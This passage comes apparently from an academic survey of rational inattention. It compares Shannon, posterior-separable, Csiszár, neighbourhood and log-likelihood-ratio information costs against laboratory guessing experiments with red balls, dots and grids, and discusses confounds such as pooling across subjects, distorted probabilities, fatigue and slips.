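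This is a straight line in *q*, so the best share is 0 or 1, unless *c* equals 71.7, when every share is equally good. Bloedel and colleagues prove that the same holds for every symmetric posterior-separable cost, meaning one that doesn't change when the states swap places. If the cost is not symmetric, the subject may combine the safe option with some of the bets, but not all.

The subject who takes many small looks, each at the same fixed cost, shows why. If they look for a while and find the two states equally likely again, they face the same problem as at the start, so if looking was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now. A real person might give up at this point because they are tired, or because another look at the same screen would tell them less than the first did, but posterior-separable costs cannot account for either reason.

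*Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) shows more generally that a subject with a posterior-separable cost never needs to use more options than there are states. The guess with a safe option has *n* states and *n* + 1 options, so the subject can always do equally well without one of them.

### Costs that make mixing cheaper

The straight line in the last calculation comes from assuming that the cost of mixing two strategies is the average of their costs. Under a posterior-separable cost, tossing a coin to decide whether to study each screen costs exactly half as much as studying every screen. Inconclusive evidence becomes possible if the coin toss strategy costs less than half as much.

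The power cost that Dean and Neligh fitted to the four-reward experiment has this property. Its exponent is 4.23, so halving the average amount of information cuts the cost by about 95 per cent. Generalised entropy, which fitted the same data equally well, is symmetric and posterior-separable. The two estimated costs give the following predictions if a right bet pays 100 points.

| Safe payoff in points | Safe choices under generalised entropy | Safe choices under the power cost | Accuracy of the remaining bets under the power cost |
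|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| 70 | 0% | 63% | 86% |
| 80 | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | over 99% |

Under generalised entropy, the subject switches completely from betting to the safe option when the safe payoff reaches about 72 points. Under the power cost, the subject starts to use the safe option at about 63 points, then bets less often and more accurately as the safe payoff rises, but never stops betting altogether. Adding a safe option would therefore make the two formulas easy to tell apart.

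Bloedel and colleagues obtain inconclusive evidence from a different family, which they call *Csiszár information* after the information theorist Imre Csiszár, who studied it in 1972. The cost of an information structure is

min over α of Σ μ(θ) Σ α(s) φ(P(s|θ)/α(s)),

where the outer sum runs over the states θ and the inner one over the signals *s*. Here α is a benchmark set of signal probabilities, the same for every state. The function φ is convex, with φ(1) = 0 and no negative values. It adds a penalty whenever a signal is more or less common in some state than in the benchmark. The cost is the total penalty under whichever benchmark makes it smallest. An uninformative structure has the same signal probabilities in every state, so it costs nothing.

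This is the Shannon cost when φ(t) = κ(t ln t − t + 1). Bloedel and colleagues prove that, with three or more states and a smooth enough φ, the Shannon cost is the only member of the family that always predicts the same choices as some posterior-separable cost.

A simple alternative is φ(t) = κ(t − 1)²/2, for which they derive a formula for the optimal choices. Take two states, a reward of 100 points, κ at 125 and a safe payoff of 60. A subject who always studies the balls and bets is right 70 per cent of the time at a cost of 10 points, which leaves 60. A subject who never looks also gets 60. Under a posterior-separable cost, every mixture of the two would be worth 60 as well. Under this cost, the subject can do slightly better by using all three options:

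| | Share of screens |
|---|---|
| Right bet | 34% |
| Wrong bet | 14% |
| Safe option | 52% |

The average reward is 0.34 × 100 + 0.52 × 60 = 65.2 points, and the information costs 5.1, which leaves 60.1.

The advantage of mixing is only a tenth of a point, and it disappears if the safe payoff falls below about 59.6 or rises above about 60.4. Csiszár costs therefore allow inconclusive evidence over a range of payoffs, but the range can be so narrow that an experiment would be unlikely to find it. The power cost in the previous table gives a range of 37 points.

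The 2025 draft explains the existence of a range by an analogy with gambling. From φ one can construct another convex function, ψ(t), which is the largest value of *tu* − φ(*u*) over all *u* ≥ 0. Using the safe option alongside every bet can be optimal only if

(1/n) ψ(w − λ) + ((n − 1)/n) ψ(−λ) = ψ(c − λ),

where λ is a number that depends on how the subject uses the options. If we read ψ as the utility function of a gambler with wealth −λ, the equation requires *c* to be the sure amount that this gambler finds exactly as good as a 1-in-*n* chance of *w*.

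For the Shannon cost, ψ is exponential and the gambler's sure amount is the same at any wealth, so only one value of *c* can satisfy the equation. For other costs, the amount can change with wealth, and λ can vary with *c* so that the equation holds for many values of *c*. Bloedel and colleagues show that a range of values works whenever the ratio ψ″/ψ′ steadily rises or falls between −*w* and *w*.

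### What existing data can test

Denti's article also gives conditions for checking posterior separability in choice data. NIAC reassigns whole information structures, but Denti's condition allows single posteriors to move between problems, as long as the posteriors in each problem still average to the prior. Under a posterior-separable cost, such moves don't change the total cost, so they must not raise the total reward.

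In the ball task with four rewards, this means that neither bet can become less reliable as the reward rises. If a belief at the higher reward lay between the two beliefs at the lower one, swapping beliefs between the problems could give the higher-paying problem the more extreme beliefs at no extra information cost. The pooled choices pass this test, which is stricter than NIAC. As the reward rises from 5 to 95 points, bets on 49 are right 65, 69, 70 and 74 per cent of the time, and bets on 51 are right 70, 73, 75 and 77 per cent.

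As Denti points out in an online appendix, the experiment with changing priors cannot test the condition. The bets and rewards were the same at every prior, so moving posteriors between problems never changes the total reward. The prediction that posteriors stay the same when the prior changes also requires *T* to be strictly convex, which Denti does not assume.

Denti applies the theory to laboratory data and concludes that posterior separability is a compelling assumption in some situations but not in others. Denti also proposes a more general cost to address some of the assumption's shortcomings.

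A search found no experiment that adds a safe option to a pure guessing task and varies the safe payoff. The closest is Dean and Neligh's three-option problem, which has two states and offers a sure 50 points or a bet on either state. Under a posterior-separable cost, each subject should use at most two of the three options, except in a tie. But the frequencies in the table above cover only the small bet, so they don't show how many subjects used all three.

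Researchers running an experiment of this kind would have to analyze each subject separately. If everyone switched abruptly from betting to the safe option, but at different payoffs, the pooled choices would change gradually and the evidence would look inconclusive. They should also record response times. Someone who skips half the screens and takes the safe payoff can produce the same choices as someone who studies every screen and gives up on half. In both cases the safe choices are unrelated to the balls, but the second person takes longer to make them.

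## Many states, some harder to tell apart

Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments still has only two bets but many more possible numbers of red balls. In the largest version, a screen shows 100 balls, of which anywhere from 41 to 60 are red. One bet wins if the number of red balls is 50 or lower, and the other wins if it is 51 or higher. People can fairly easily see that 60 red balls are a majority, but 51 look much like 50. Economists use the term *perceptual distance* for how easily people can tell states apart.

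### Why the Shannon model ignores distance

In the Shannon formula, choice probabilities depend on the state only through the payoffs of the available bets. The bet on the lower half pays $10 whether there are 41 red balls or 50, so subjects should place it equally often in both cases.

A subject earns nothing by distinguishing 41 from 50, because both are on the same side of the threshold. Suppose a subject is right 90 per cent of the time for half the numbers on each side and 70 per cent of the time for the other half. The subject would earn just as much by being right 80 per cent of the time for every number, and this would require about 14 per cent less mutual information.

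If each action has the same payoff across several states, an analyst can merge those states into one with their combined probability without changing the predicted behaviour. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin and colleagues call this general property *invariance under compression*. Twenty possible numbers of red balls compress to two states, "lower half" and "upper half", so accuracy should be the same with 8 possible numbers as with 20.

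Caplin, Dean and Leahy regard this as an ideal form of attention, in which only information about payoffs matters. They prove that among posterior-separable costs whose function *T* does not change with the prior, only the Shannon cost always has this property. In the published article, they also describe a wider class, *invariant posterior-separable* costs, under which learning depends only on uncertainty about payoffs.

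When all the numbers are equally likely, any strictly convex cost that stays the same when states swap places implies the narrower prediction of equal accuracy at every number. The prediction therefore does not depend on Shannon entropy. The power cost and generalised entropy, which fitted the slow response to rewards, also imply it.

### Accuracy near the threshold

Twenty-three students at New York University took part in a single session in June 2013. They faced four problems, each with between 8 and 20 possible numbers of red balls, all equally likely, and answered 50 questions on each problem. In the problem with 8 possible numbers, the numbers ran from 47 to 54. A correct bet paid $10 if the computer drew that question for payment.

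In all four problems, subjects made more mistakes near the threshold. Each additional ball of distance from it raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average, which was significant at the 0.1 per cent level. At that rate, accuracy would rise by 29 percentage points between 51 and 60 red balls. Accuracy at any one number of red balls is estimated imprecisely, since the problem with 20 numbers has only about 58 answers for each, but the trend is clear.

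The reward never changed, so this experiment cannot show whether subjects adjusted their attention. Someone with a fixed, noisy impression of the screen would also do better when the number was far from the threshold. The result does rule out an attention cost function that treats all the numbers alike.

Dewan and Neligh found a similar pattern in the dots task, where subjects had to name the exact number. If all wrong answers were equally likely, about 40 per cent of errors would miss by one dot and 10 per cent by four. Errors differed from this equal-likelihood benchmark at the 5 per cent level for 26 of the 42 responsive subjects, and for 45 of the 70 who passed NIAS and NIAC. The way people count may explain part of this. When there are 42 dots, someone who skips one will say 41, but has to skip four to say 38.

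Psychologists have long known that accuracy varies smoothly with distance from the threshold between two answers. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, cite experiments in which subjects judge whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The share answering "right" rather than "left" rises along an S-shaped curve as the movement changes from strongly left to strongly right. The Shannon model instead predicts that this share is constant on each side of the threshold and jumps at the threshold.

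The effect occurs with numbers as well as pictures. When people have to say quickly whether a two-digit number is larger or smaller than 65, they are slower and make more mistakes with numbers close to 65. Sharing a first digit with 65 does not fully explain this.

Whether behaviour jumps or changes smoothly can affect how many equilibria an economic model has. In one model of a currency crisis, speculators attack a currency if they think its reserves are low enough for the attack to succeed. If they can all switch abruptly at the same level of reserves, many switching levels are possible in equilibrium, because each speculator wants to attack when the others do. Under Hébert and Woodford's costs, the probability of attacking changes smoothly with reserves, which leaves only one equilibrium.

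### An extra cost for neighbouring states

Hébert and Woodford group the states into overlapping *neighbourhoods*. States that share a neighbourhood are hard to tell apart, and each neighbourhood X has its own cost parameter κ(X). When uncertainty within a neighbourhood is measured by Shannon entropy, the total cost is

cost = Σ κ(X) μ(X) [H(prior within X) − average H(posterior within X)],

where the sum runs over the neighbourhoods and μ(X) is the prior probability that the true state is in X. The term in square brackets is how much the subject would learn, on average, about *which* state in X is true, if the true state is in X. With a single neighbourhood containing every state, this is the Shannon cost.

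Suppose the number of red balls is equally likely to be 49, 50, 51 or 52. As Dean and Neligh do in their estimates, we can use one global neighbourhood with all four numbers and a local one for each adjacent pair: {49, 50}, {50, 51} and {51, 52}. Finding out whether the number is in the lower or upper half separates only one adjacent pair, 50 and 51, while finding out whether it is odd or even separates all three. The two questions cost the same to answer under the Shannon model, but with these neighbourhoods the odd-or-even question has three times the local cost.

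This also changes how accurate a subject should be at each number. Suppose a right bet on the lower or upper half pays $10, the global κ is $5, and there are no local costs. The subject should then be right 88 per cent of the time at every number. If each local neighbourhood also has a κ of $5, the subject should be right 84 per cent of the time at 49 and 52, but only 76 per cent at 50 and 51. The subject accepts more mistakes at 50 and 51 because high accuracy there would require distinguishing sharply between two neighbouring numbers.

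Hébert and Woodford derive their information costs from assumptions about what should be hard to learn. For example, if 50 and 51 share a neighbourhood, finding out whether the number is "50 or 51" should cost less than checking for each separately, because the combined question doesn't require telling them apart. If they share no neighbourhood, the two approaches should cost the same. The costs are posterior-separable, so they still predict that posteriors stay the same when the prior changes slightly.

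### A price for each pair of states

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, reach perceptual distance from a different starting point, constant marginal costs. Two independent looks should cost the sum of their separate costs, and a look that works only half the time should cost half as much. Together with a continuity condition and the requirement that equally informative looks cost the same, this implies the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*:

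cost = Σ β(i,j) Σ P(s|i) ln[P(s|i)/P(s|j)].

The outer sum runs over all ordered pairs of different states *i* and *j*, and the inner one over the signals *s*. The inner sum measures how strongly the signals favour *i* over *j*, on average, when *i* is true. The coefficient β(i,j) is the cost per unit of that evidence.

For states that are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues propose β(i,j) = κ/(i − j)². For evidence of equal strength, separating 50 from 51 then costs four times as much as separating 50 from 52, and a hundred times as much as separating 50 from 60.

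The table compares the three costs in the four-state example, for a subject who is equally likely to answer correctly at every number. The global and local κ are equal, and the cost of the first question is set to 1 in each column.

| Question about 49, 50, 51 and 52 | Shannon | Neighbourhoods | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or upper half? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle pair or outer pair? | 1 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
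| Odd or even? | 1 | 1.67 | 1.93 |

The log-likelihood-ratio cost does not depend on the prior, so it avoids one objection to the entropy cost. But it assigns an infinite cost to learning the state with certainty, and some subjects in these experiments seem to do exactly that by counting every ball for a modest reward.

It also would not explain the slow response to rewards in the two-state ball task, because its slope rises only about as much as the Shannon cost's slope between 67 and 75 per cent accuracy.

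### Learning about attributes

In 2025, Bloedel and colleagues proposed that people represent the states by a smaller set of *attributes*, and learn about the attributes as if they were the states. A subject might sort screens into "mostly blue", "about even" and "mostly red". If screens with 50 and 51 red balls both usually look about even, learning more about that attribute does little to tell them apart.

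One version of their model adds hardwired limits of this kind, which the subject does not choose, to Csiszár information. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto give conditions under which this version produces the S-shaped curve that psychologists observe.

Another version, *nested Shannon entropy*, puts similar states into groups called nests. The subject learns which nest contains the true state, and then which state within it is true. This would suit Caplin and Dean's experiment with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, where 29 and 31 would form one nest and 69 and 71 the other. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto show that nested entropy is closely related to Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood costs.

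Raising the reward could help distinguish a hardwired limit from a neighbourhood cost. Accuracy at the threshold should keep rising with the reward if separating 50 from 51 just takes effort, but should level off below 100 per cent if the limit is hardwired. A hardwired limit seems unlikely when people can take as long as they like to count the balls.

### Fitting the costs to the data

Dean and Neligh fitted neighbourhood costs to the pooled choices from this experiment, and then to the choices from both this experiment and the one with four rewards. They also tried neighbourhood costs that raise mutual information to a power or replace Shannon entropy with generalised entropy. The table shows the BIC, for which lower is better.

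| Cost function | Many-state experiment | Both experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 485 | 1,689 |
| Neighbourhoods, Shannon entropy | 326 | 1,690 |
| Neighbourhoods, power | 334 | 670 |
| Neighbourhoods, generalised entropy | 334 | 647 |

In the many-state experiment, adding neighbourhoods greatly improves the fit. The Shannon model's best-fitting κ is $7.38, which implies an accuracy of about 80 per cent at every number, whereas the neighbourhood models can match the lower accuracy near 50. Using a power or generalised entropy does not improve the fit further. The estimated power (0.94) and ρ (1.05) are both close to 1, the value that gives the Shannon form. This is unsurprising, since the reward was always $10.

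Fitting the Shannon model to both experiments together gives a high κ of $23.49, because subjects in the reward experiment responded weakly to large rewards. At that value, the model predicts that subjects in the many-state experiment would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Adding only neighbourhoods to Shannon entropy no longer helps, because the global κ still has to be high. The local κ then falls from $5.04 to $0.38, so the model loses most of its ability to explain the mistakes near the threshold.

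Only the models that combine neighbourhoods with a slower response to rewards fit both experiments reasonably well. Dean and Neligh did not include a model with a slower response but no neighbourhoods in the joint comparison, so the joint scores alone don't show that both changes are needed. The evidence for neighbourhoods comes from the many-state experiment, where the other costs predict equal accuracy at every number.

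Even the best joint model fits much worse than separate estimates for the two experiments. With generalised entropy, the AIC is 624 for the joint model, compared with a total of 357 for the separate models. The experiments had different subjects, who may have had different attention costs. One experiment paid $10 in cash and the other paid in chances of winning $40, and the joint model assumes that $40 is worth exactly four times as much as $10. I therefore put little weight on the joint parameter values.

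The individual results also support perceptual distance. By AIC, a neighbourhood model fits best for 73 per cent of subjects in the many-state experiment, which had few subjects.

| Best-fitting model | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods, Shannon entropy | 10 |
| Neighbourhoods, power | 6 |
| Neighbourhoods, generalised entropy | 1 |
| Shannon | 4 |
| No learning | 2 |

Dean and Neligh's published article retains the broad conclusion that the best-fitting model allows a more flexible response to rewards and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

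### Are adjacent pairs the right neighbourhoods?

The researcher has to decide which states are neighbours, because the theory doesn't specify them. Dean and Neligh chose adjacent pairs, so if the only possible numbers in a problem are 49 and 51, the two share no local neighbourhood and only the global cost applies. The same is true if the only possible numbers are 47 and 53, or 41 and 60. The model therefore makes the odd prediction that all three problems are equally hard.

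This is hard to believe, and Dean and Neligh used 47 and 53 in the experiment with changing priors because they are easier to tell apart than 49 and 51. Wider neighbourhoods would help capture this difference. If every run of five consecutive numbers formed a neighbourhood, 49 and 51 would share three neighbourhoods, while 47 and 53 would share none. But a researcher with enough freedom to choose the neighbourhoods could fit many patterns of mistakes after the fact. A better test would estimate the neighbourhoods from one set of numbers and use them to predict mistakes with another set.

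### Which states does the subject see?

A more basic objection is that even the simple task with 49 or 51 red balls has many states, since the balls can be arranged in many ways, as Hébert and Woodford point out. With the positions of 100 balls fixed, there are about 10²⁹ ways to colour 49 of them red. Economists usually merge these arrangements into one state.

Under the Shannon model this makes no difference, because all the arrangements with 49 red balls have the same payoffs. But that argument relies on invariance under compression, which the many-state experiment calls into question. Without it, some arrangements may be easier than others, for example if most of the red balls are on one side.

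Mixing easy and hard screens can make a subject's accuracy rise more slowly with rewards than the Shannon model predicts, even if the model is correct for each screen. But this could explain the pooled results from the four-reward experiment only if the screens differed enormously. If about a third were obvious at a glance and the rest had a κ of nearly 200 points, accuracy would rise from 67 per cent at 5 points to 75 per cent at 95, as it did in the experiment. Dean and Neligh argue that random arrangements of 100 balls should not vary much in difficulty, and I find that a convincing argument against differences this large.

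Researchers could check whether different arrangements can be treated as one state by showing the same screens to many subjects. Merging the arrangements is a reasonable simplification if accuracy hardly varies between screens, but a mistake if everyone finds the same screens easy.

Dean and Neligh also suggest studying a model in which the subject has to learn separately about the colour of each ball. Perceptual distance could then arise without a special cost for telling neighbouring numbers apart. Suppose a subject checks 50 of the 100 balls at random and bets on the more common colour among them, tossing a coin if they tie. This subject will be right about 98 per cent of the time with 60 red balls, but only about 58 per cent of the time with 51. Each ball takes the same effort to check, but 51 is harder than 60 because the sample is more likely to have the wrong majority.

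## What else could produce the same choices

Experimenters infer the cost of attention from people's bets, assuming that people value each additional point equally and make mistakes only because they lack information. Other factors can produce the same bets, and some of them would make a correct cost function look wrong.

### Averages over people and over screens

Suppose that everyone in a group follows the Shannon model exactly, but half have a κ of 2 points and half have a κ of 200. An experimenter who pools their answers in a two-state guess gets these averages:

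| Reward in points | Accuracy with κ = 2 | Accuracy with κ = 200 | Average accuracy | κ implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 51% | 72% | 5 |
| 40 | 100% | 55% | 77% | 32 |
| 70 | 100% | 59% | 79% | 52 |
| 95 | 100% | 62% | 81% | 66 |

In a group where some people have a κ of 2 and others a κ of 200, the κ implied by their pooled choices rises from 5 to 66 as the reward grows, although nobody's κ changes. The people with a κ of 2 soon get everything right, and after that only the people with a κ of 200 can raise the average. Differences between people could also explain why the pooled κ rose from 7 to 86 in the ball task, so the pooled choices can't refute the Shannon model on their own.

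Dean and Neligh tested each person separately, so pooling can't explain their results. Accuracy responded more slowly than the Shannon model predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons and more quickly in 8. If everyone followed the model, a 5 per cent error rate would produce about 11 departures, roughly half in each direction.

One person's answers can still include a mix of easy and hard screens, but κ would have to be 100 times as high on the hard screens as on the easy ones to produce the averages in the table.

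Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, deliberately varied the difficulty of a task that asked 100 online subjects whether a grid had more red dots or more blue ones. The easy grids had 100 dots and a majority of 8, and the hard grids had 225 dots and a majority of 5. Subjects had up to 30 seconds, and earned 75 points for a right answer and 25 for a wrong one. They were right 84 per cent of the time on the easy grids and 61 per cent on the hard ones. If we treat the subjects as one person with a Shannon cost, κ was about 30 points for the easy grids and 112 for the hard ones.

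Even this large change in the task multiplied κ by less than four, so chance differences between arrangements may explain part of the pattern but are unlikely to explain all of it. An experimenter could check by showing each arrangement at two different rewards, rotated so that nobody recognises it, and comparing accuracy between the two rewards for each arrangement.

### What a chance of winning is worth

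Probability points solve the problem of unknown utility only if people value a 40 per cent chance of a prize exactly eight times as much as a 5 per cent chance. Suppose instead that a subject treats *w* points as if they were worth v(w). The best accuracy *P* then satisfies

v(w) = C′(P),

where C′ is the slope of the information cost. The experimenter sees only which *P* goes with which *w*. For any convex cost with a smooth slope, there is some v that makes the equation hold at every reward. A steeply rising cost and a flattened sense of probability can therefore produce the same response curve.

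Dewan and Neligh acknowledge that their design can't separate inattention from distorted probabilities without assuming a formula for the distortion. They repeated their analysis with flexible formulas for it and report that their qualitative results were "largely unchanged". They also point out that distorted probabilities may themselves result from inattention, so the two explanations may overlap.

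Distorted probabilities of a realistic size could explain part of the slow response in the ball task, but not all of it. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a widely used formula in which people treat a 5 per cent chance like 13 per cent and a 95 per cent chance like 79 per cent. Under this formula, the largest reward in the ball task is worth six times the smallest instead of 19 times. For the Shannon model to fit the choices, it would have to be worth only about one and a half times the smallest. The implied κ therefore still rises, from 19 points at the smallest reward to 72 at the largest.

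Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove more generally that if an analyst knows the information cost exactly but not the person's utility, almost any pattern of choices from a single list of options is close to optimal for some utility function. The cost does restrict choices across lists, however. For many smooth costs, a person's choices from a full list determine what they will choose from any shorter list drawn from it.

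This suggests a test that distorted probabilities can't affect. Suppose a subject guesses which of three equally likely numbers is true, choosing the right one 70 per cent of the time and each wrong one 15 per cent of the time. The experimenter then removes the bet on one number, but all three numbers remain possible and the reward stays the same. When the true number is one of the two the subject can still bet on, the Shannon model predicts that the right bet will remain 70/15 = 4.7 times as likely as the wrong one, so the subject should be right 82 per cent of the time.

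Under the power cost that fitted the ball task, accuracy should be 90 per cent, because the subject now needs less information overall and so the last unit costs less. Neither prediction depends on how much the subject values the reward, as long as that value is the same both times.

### Time, fatigue and slips

Spurlino argues that keeping everyone in the laboratory until the last subject has finished, as Dean and Neligh did, causes its own problems. Some people may look longer because they have nothing else to do, and some may hurry because they feel that others are waiting for them. They can also hear how fast their neighbours are clicking. Spurlino therefore ran the dot experiment online, where people could leave when they finished.

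When participants can leave as soon as they finish, the cost of attention includes the value of their time. In Spurlino's experiment, a right answer about a grid earned 50 points more than a wrong one, but only one round in 159 counted towards the $10 prize, so the difference was worth about 3 cents. Someone who could earn $10 an hour elsewhere would give up about 8 cents by using the full 30 seconds. Laboratory estimates suit settings in which people have to stay, such as a shift at work, and online estimates suit settings in which they can leave.

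In the ball task, accuracy fell after the first block of questions by nearly as much as the largest reward raised it. The rewards came in random order, so fatigue should average out across people, but it can still distort any one person's results.

Dewan and Neligh avoided this problem by mixing large and small rewards throughout the task. Their estimates still average over fresh and tired answers, but this distorts them little. If someone's κ doubled from 20 to 40 halfway through a session, their combined answers would imply a κ of 27 at a reward of 10 points and 31 at 80. Fatigue also isn't inevitable. Spurlino's subjects played 120 rounds of a game after the practice questions, and their choices showed no significant trend.

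A person may also know the right answer and click on the wrong one. Such slips matter most at large rewards, where there would otherwise be few mistakes. If a subject with a κ of 20 clicks on the bet they didn't intend 5 per cent of the time, the implied κ is 22 for a reward of 5 points and 34 for a reward of 95. Slips therefore make people look less responsive to rewards than they are.

Slips, where people know the answer but click the wrong one, can't explain much of the ball data. People would have to slip one time in four to keep accuracy down to 75 per cent at the largest reward, yet some subjects were right on nearly every screen. Experimenters could measure the rate of slips directly by including a few screens with 90 red balls, where the answer is obvious without counting.

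### Knowing the answer but not acting on it

Some economists explain mistakes by a *control cost*. In these models, a person knows the state but finds it costly to choose the best action reliably. In each state, the person picks the probability p(a) of each action *a* to maximise

Σ [p(a) u(a,θ) − c(p(a))],

where the function *c* makes it costly to concentrate all the probability on one action. If c(t) = κ(t ln t − t + 1), the best accuracy in a two-state guess satisfies

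w = κ ln P − κ ln(1 − P).

This is the Shannon response curve, although the person in this model has nothing to learn.

Bloedel and colleagues show that the match also holds for information costs other than Shannon's in every *exchangeable* problem, meaning that swapping the actions' labels changes neither the payoffs nor the prior. A guess with equally likely states and equal rewards is such a problem. With *n* actions, a person whose information cost is Csiszár information based on φ behaves exactly like someone with a control cost of c(t) = φ(nt)/n, so no response curve from such a guess, however precise, can show whether people fail to learn the answer or fail to act on it.

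The two explanations predict different choices in less symmetric problems. If people know the state, its prior probability shouldn't affect their choices. But when Dean and Neligh raised the prior probability of 47 red balls from 0.5 to 0.85, subjects became much more likely to bet on 47 when there were actually 53.

Control costs also imply monotonicity, but subjects violated it when Dean and Neligh added the large bet on 49. Control costs may add to people's mistakes, but they can't be the whole explanation.

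A cleaner test would add a plainly inferior option. For example, next to a bet on 49 that pays 40 points if it wins and 1 point if it loses, people could be offered one that pays 30 and 0. Under rational inattention with any Csiszár cost, nobody chooses an option that pays less than another in every state, so the inferior bet has to pay less when it loses as well as when it wins. With the logit control cost and κ at 20, people would choose the inferior bet about 60 per cent as often as the better one when there are 49 red balls, and nearly as often when there are 51.

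### Misjudging how much effort helps

All the models so far assume that people know how much accuracy they will get for their effort. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by varying the payment for accuracy and measuring how much people would pay to make a task easier.

The area under the response curve gives the net payoff from a task, so the difference between two versions' areas is how much more the easier one is worth. In the polygon task, by the fitted curves, the easiest version is worth about 1.4 points more than the hardest when a right answer pays 8 points, and 5.5 points more when it pays 32. People who understand their own attention should therefore offer about four times as much to replace the hardest version with the easiest at the higher reward.

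In all of their experiments, Bronchetti and colleagues found that people offered more when accuracy paid more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if people had correctly judged their own attention. The researchers suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically wrong about their attention costs, and that experience and feedback don't necessarily correct this.

Choices in a guessing task can't reveal whether people misjudge how much effort improves their accuracy. Suppose they think extra effort helps only half as much as it really does. They stop when the true cost of another percentage point of accuracy is half of what it would earn them. An analyst who assumes they judged correctly will conclude that attention costs twice as much as it does. If attention costs follow the Shannon model, its response curve would still fit perfectly, but the estimated κ would be twice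 the true one.

The inflated κ would still predict how these people respond to a new reward in the same task, as long as they keep making the same mistake. But it would overstate their effort, and its predictions would be wrong if someone taught them how much a careful count helps. Subjects in the guessing experiments had little chance to learn this themselves, because they usually got no feedback until the end.

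### Several costs with the same response curve

Even if people make none of these errors, a response curve may not determine the cost. If posterior-separable and other general costs are allowed, the curve determines only the cost of reaching each accuracy in that guessing task. Bloedel and colleagues show that the problem persists within the much narrower Csiszár family. For a fixed number of states, any continuous curve that starts at the accuracy of a blind guess, keeps rising and approaches 100 per cent can come from more than one Csiszár cost.

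Here is an example. Take the Shannon cost, for which φ(t) = κ(t ln t − t + 1), and add a cubic term:

φ(t) = κ[t ln t − t + 1 + (t − 1)³/3].

In a two-state guess with accuracy *P*, a right bet is 2*P* times as common as under blind guessing, and a wrong bet is 2 − 2*P* times as common. The two ratios are equally far from 1 in opposite directions, so the cubic terms cancel and the two costs are identical. With five states, the cubic terms do not cancel. The table shows the predictions for κ = 20, including a bet *against* one of the five states, which wins if any of the other four is true.

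| Reward in points | Two states, either cost | On one of five, Shannon | On one of five, cubic | Against one of five, Shannon | Against one of five, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 62% | 29% | 27% | 87% | 89% |
| 20 | 73% | 40% | 32% | 92% | 95% |
| 40 | 88% | 65% | 41% | 97% | 99% |
| 80 | 98% | 93% | 53% | over 99% | over 99% |

Someone who had measured only the two-state curve, even perfectly, couldn't predict whether an 80-point reward would produce 93 or 53 per cent accuracy with five states.

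Bloedel and colleagues prove that varying both the reward and the number of states removes this ambiguity. Only one φ can produce all the resulting curves, and bets on a single state and against a single state are enough to identify it. To see why, let *x* be how many times as common right bets are as under blind guessing, and let *y* be the same ratio for wrong bets. The reward that produces these ratios is

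w = φ′(x) − φ′(y),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. A single response curve reveals only this difference, for pairs of *x* and *y* that always move together.

When subjects bet on one of very many states, they are usually wrong even if they have learned something. Wrong bets are then nearly as common as under blind guessing, so *y* is close to 1. Since φ′(1) = 0, φ′(y) is close to 0, and the reward can be used to identify φ′(x) almost in isolation. When subjects bet against one of very many states, nearly every bet is right even under blind guessing, so *x* is close to 1 and the reward can be used to identify φ′(y). Identifying these values exactly would take an unlimited number of states, but a moderate number gives bounds.

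The equation also provides a test of the Csiszár family that needs no more than five states. An experimenter finds the reward at which a subject reaches each of four accuracies:

- 75 per cent with two states
- 50 per cent with three states
- 67 per cent with three states
- 40 per cent with five states

Under any Csiszár cost, the rewards for two and five states must have the same sum as the two rewards for three states. For the Shannon cost with κ at 20, the rewards are 22.0 and 19.6 for two and five states, and 13.9 and 27.7 for three states, so both sums are 41.6. Under the power cost that fitted the ball task, the three-state sum is more than five times the sum for two and five states, so this test would easily detect that cost. A few costs outside the Csiszár family pass by coincidence, including the Tsallis cost with *q* = 2.

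Comparing the ball task with the dots task can't replace such an experiment, because the subjects and the screens were different. The experiment also needs states that are equally easy to tell apart. Dots are a poor choice because adding more possible numbers changes how close the numbers are to one another. Asking which of several colours is the most common would be better, if the colours are equally distinct and the less common ones all appear equally often.

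### From one task to another

A cost estimated in one task would be most useful if it predicted behaviour in another, but the evidence so far is discouraging for tasks that look different. Dewan and Neligh's subjects became much more accurate on the dot task when the reward rose, but not on the angle task. In Spurlino's experiment, κ nearly quadrupled between the easy and the hard grids, so it depends on the task as well as the person.

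κ might still stay the same when only the payoffs change. The second part of Spurlino's experiment is a rough test of this, because the subjects saw the same kinds of grid while playing a game. A red player and a blue player each decide whether to accept a deal, which is equally likely to be red or blue. If both accept, the player whose colour matches the deal gets 90 points and the other gets 10. If either refuses, both get 30. Each player's grid shows the colour of the deal, and each knows whether the opponent has an easy grid or a hard one.

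A good deal for one player is a bad deal for the other, so the opponent's ability matters. Players with easy grids accepted about 80 per cent of the deals that favoured them and 30 per cent of those that didn't, while players with hard grids accepted about 65 and 50 per cent. Against an opponent with an easy grid, a player therefore gains 18 points on average by accepting a good deal (0.3 × 60) and loses 16 by accepting a bad one (0.8 × 20). Against an opponent with a hard grid, the average gain is 30 and the average loss is 13.

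Assuming that a player with an easy grid knows these figures, we can predict the player's behavior using the κ of 30 from the first part of the experiment.

| Opponent's grid | Predicted: good deals accepted | Predicted: bad deals accepted | Actual: good deals accepted | Actual: bad deals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 47% | about 80% | about 30% |
| Hard | 100% | 100% | about 80% | about 30% |

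Against an opponent with a hard grid, accepting is so attractive that the player shouldn't look at the dots at all, but real players looked carefully against both kinds of opponent. Much less was at stake than the 50 points in the first part, yet their attention fell by less than the Shannon model predicts. In the ball task, too, attention responded less to rewards than the model predicts.

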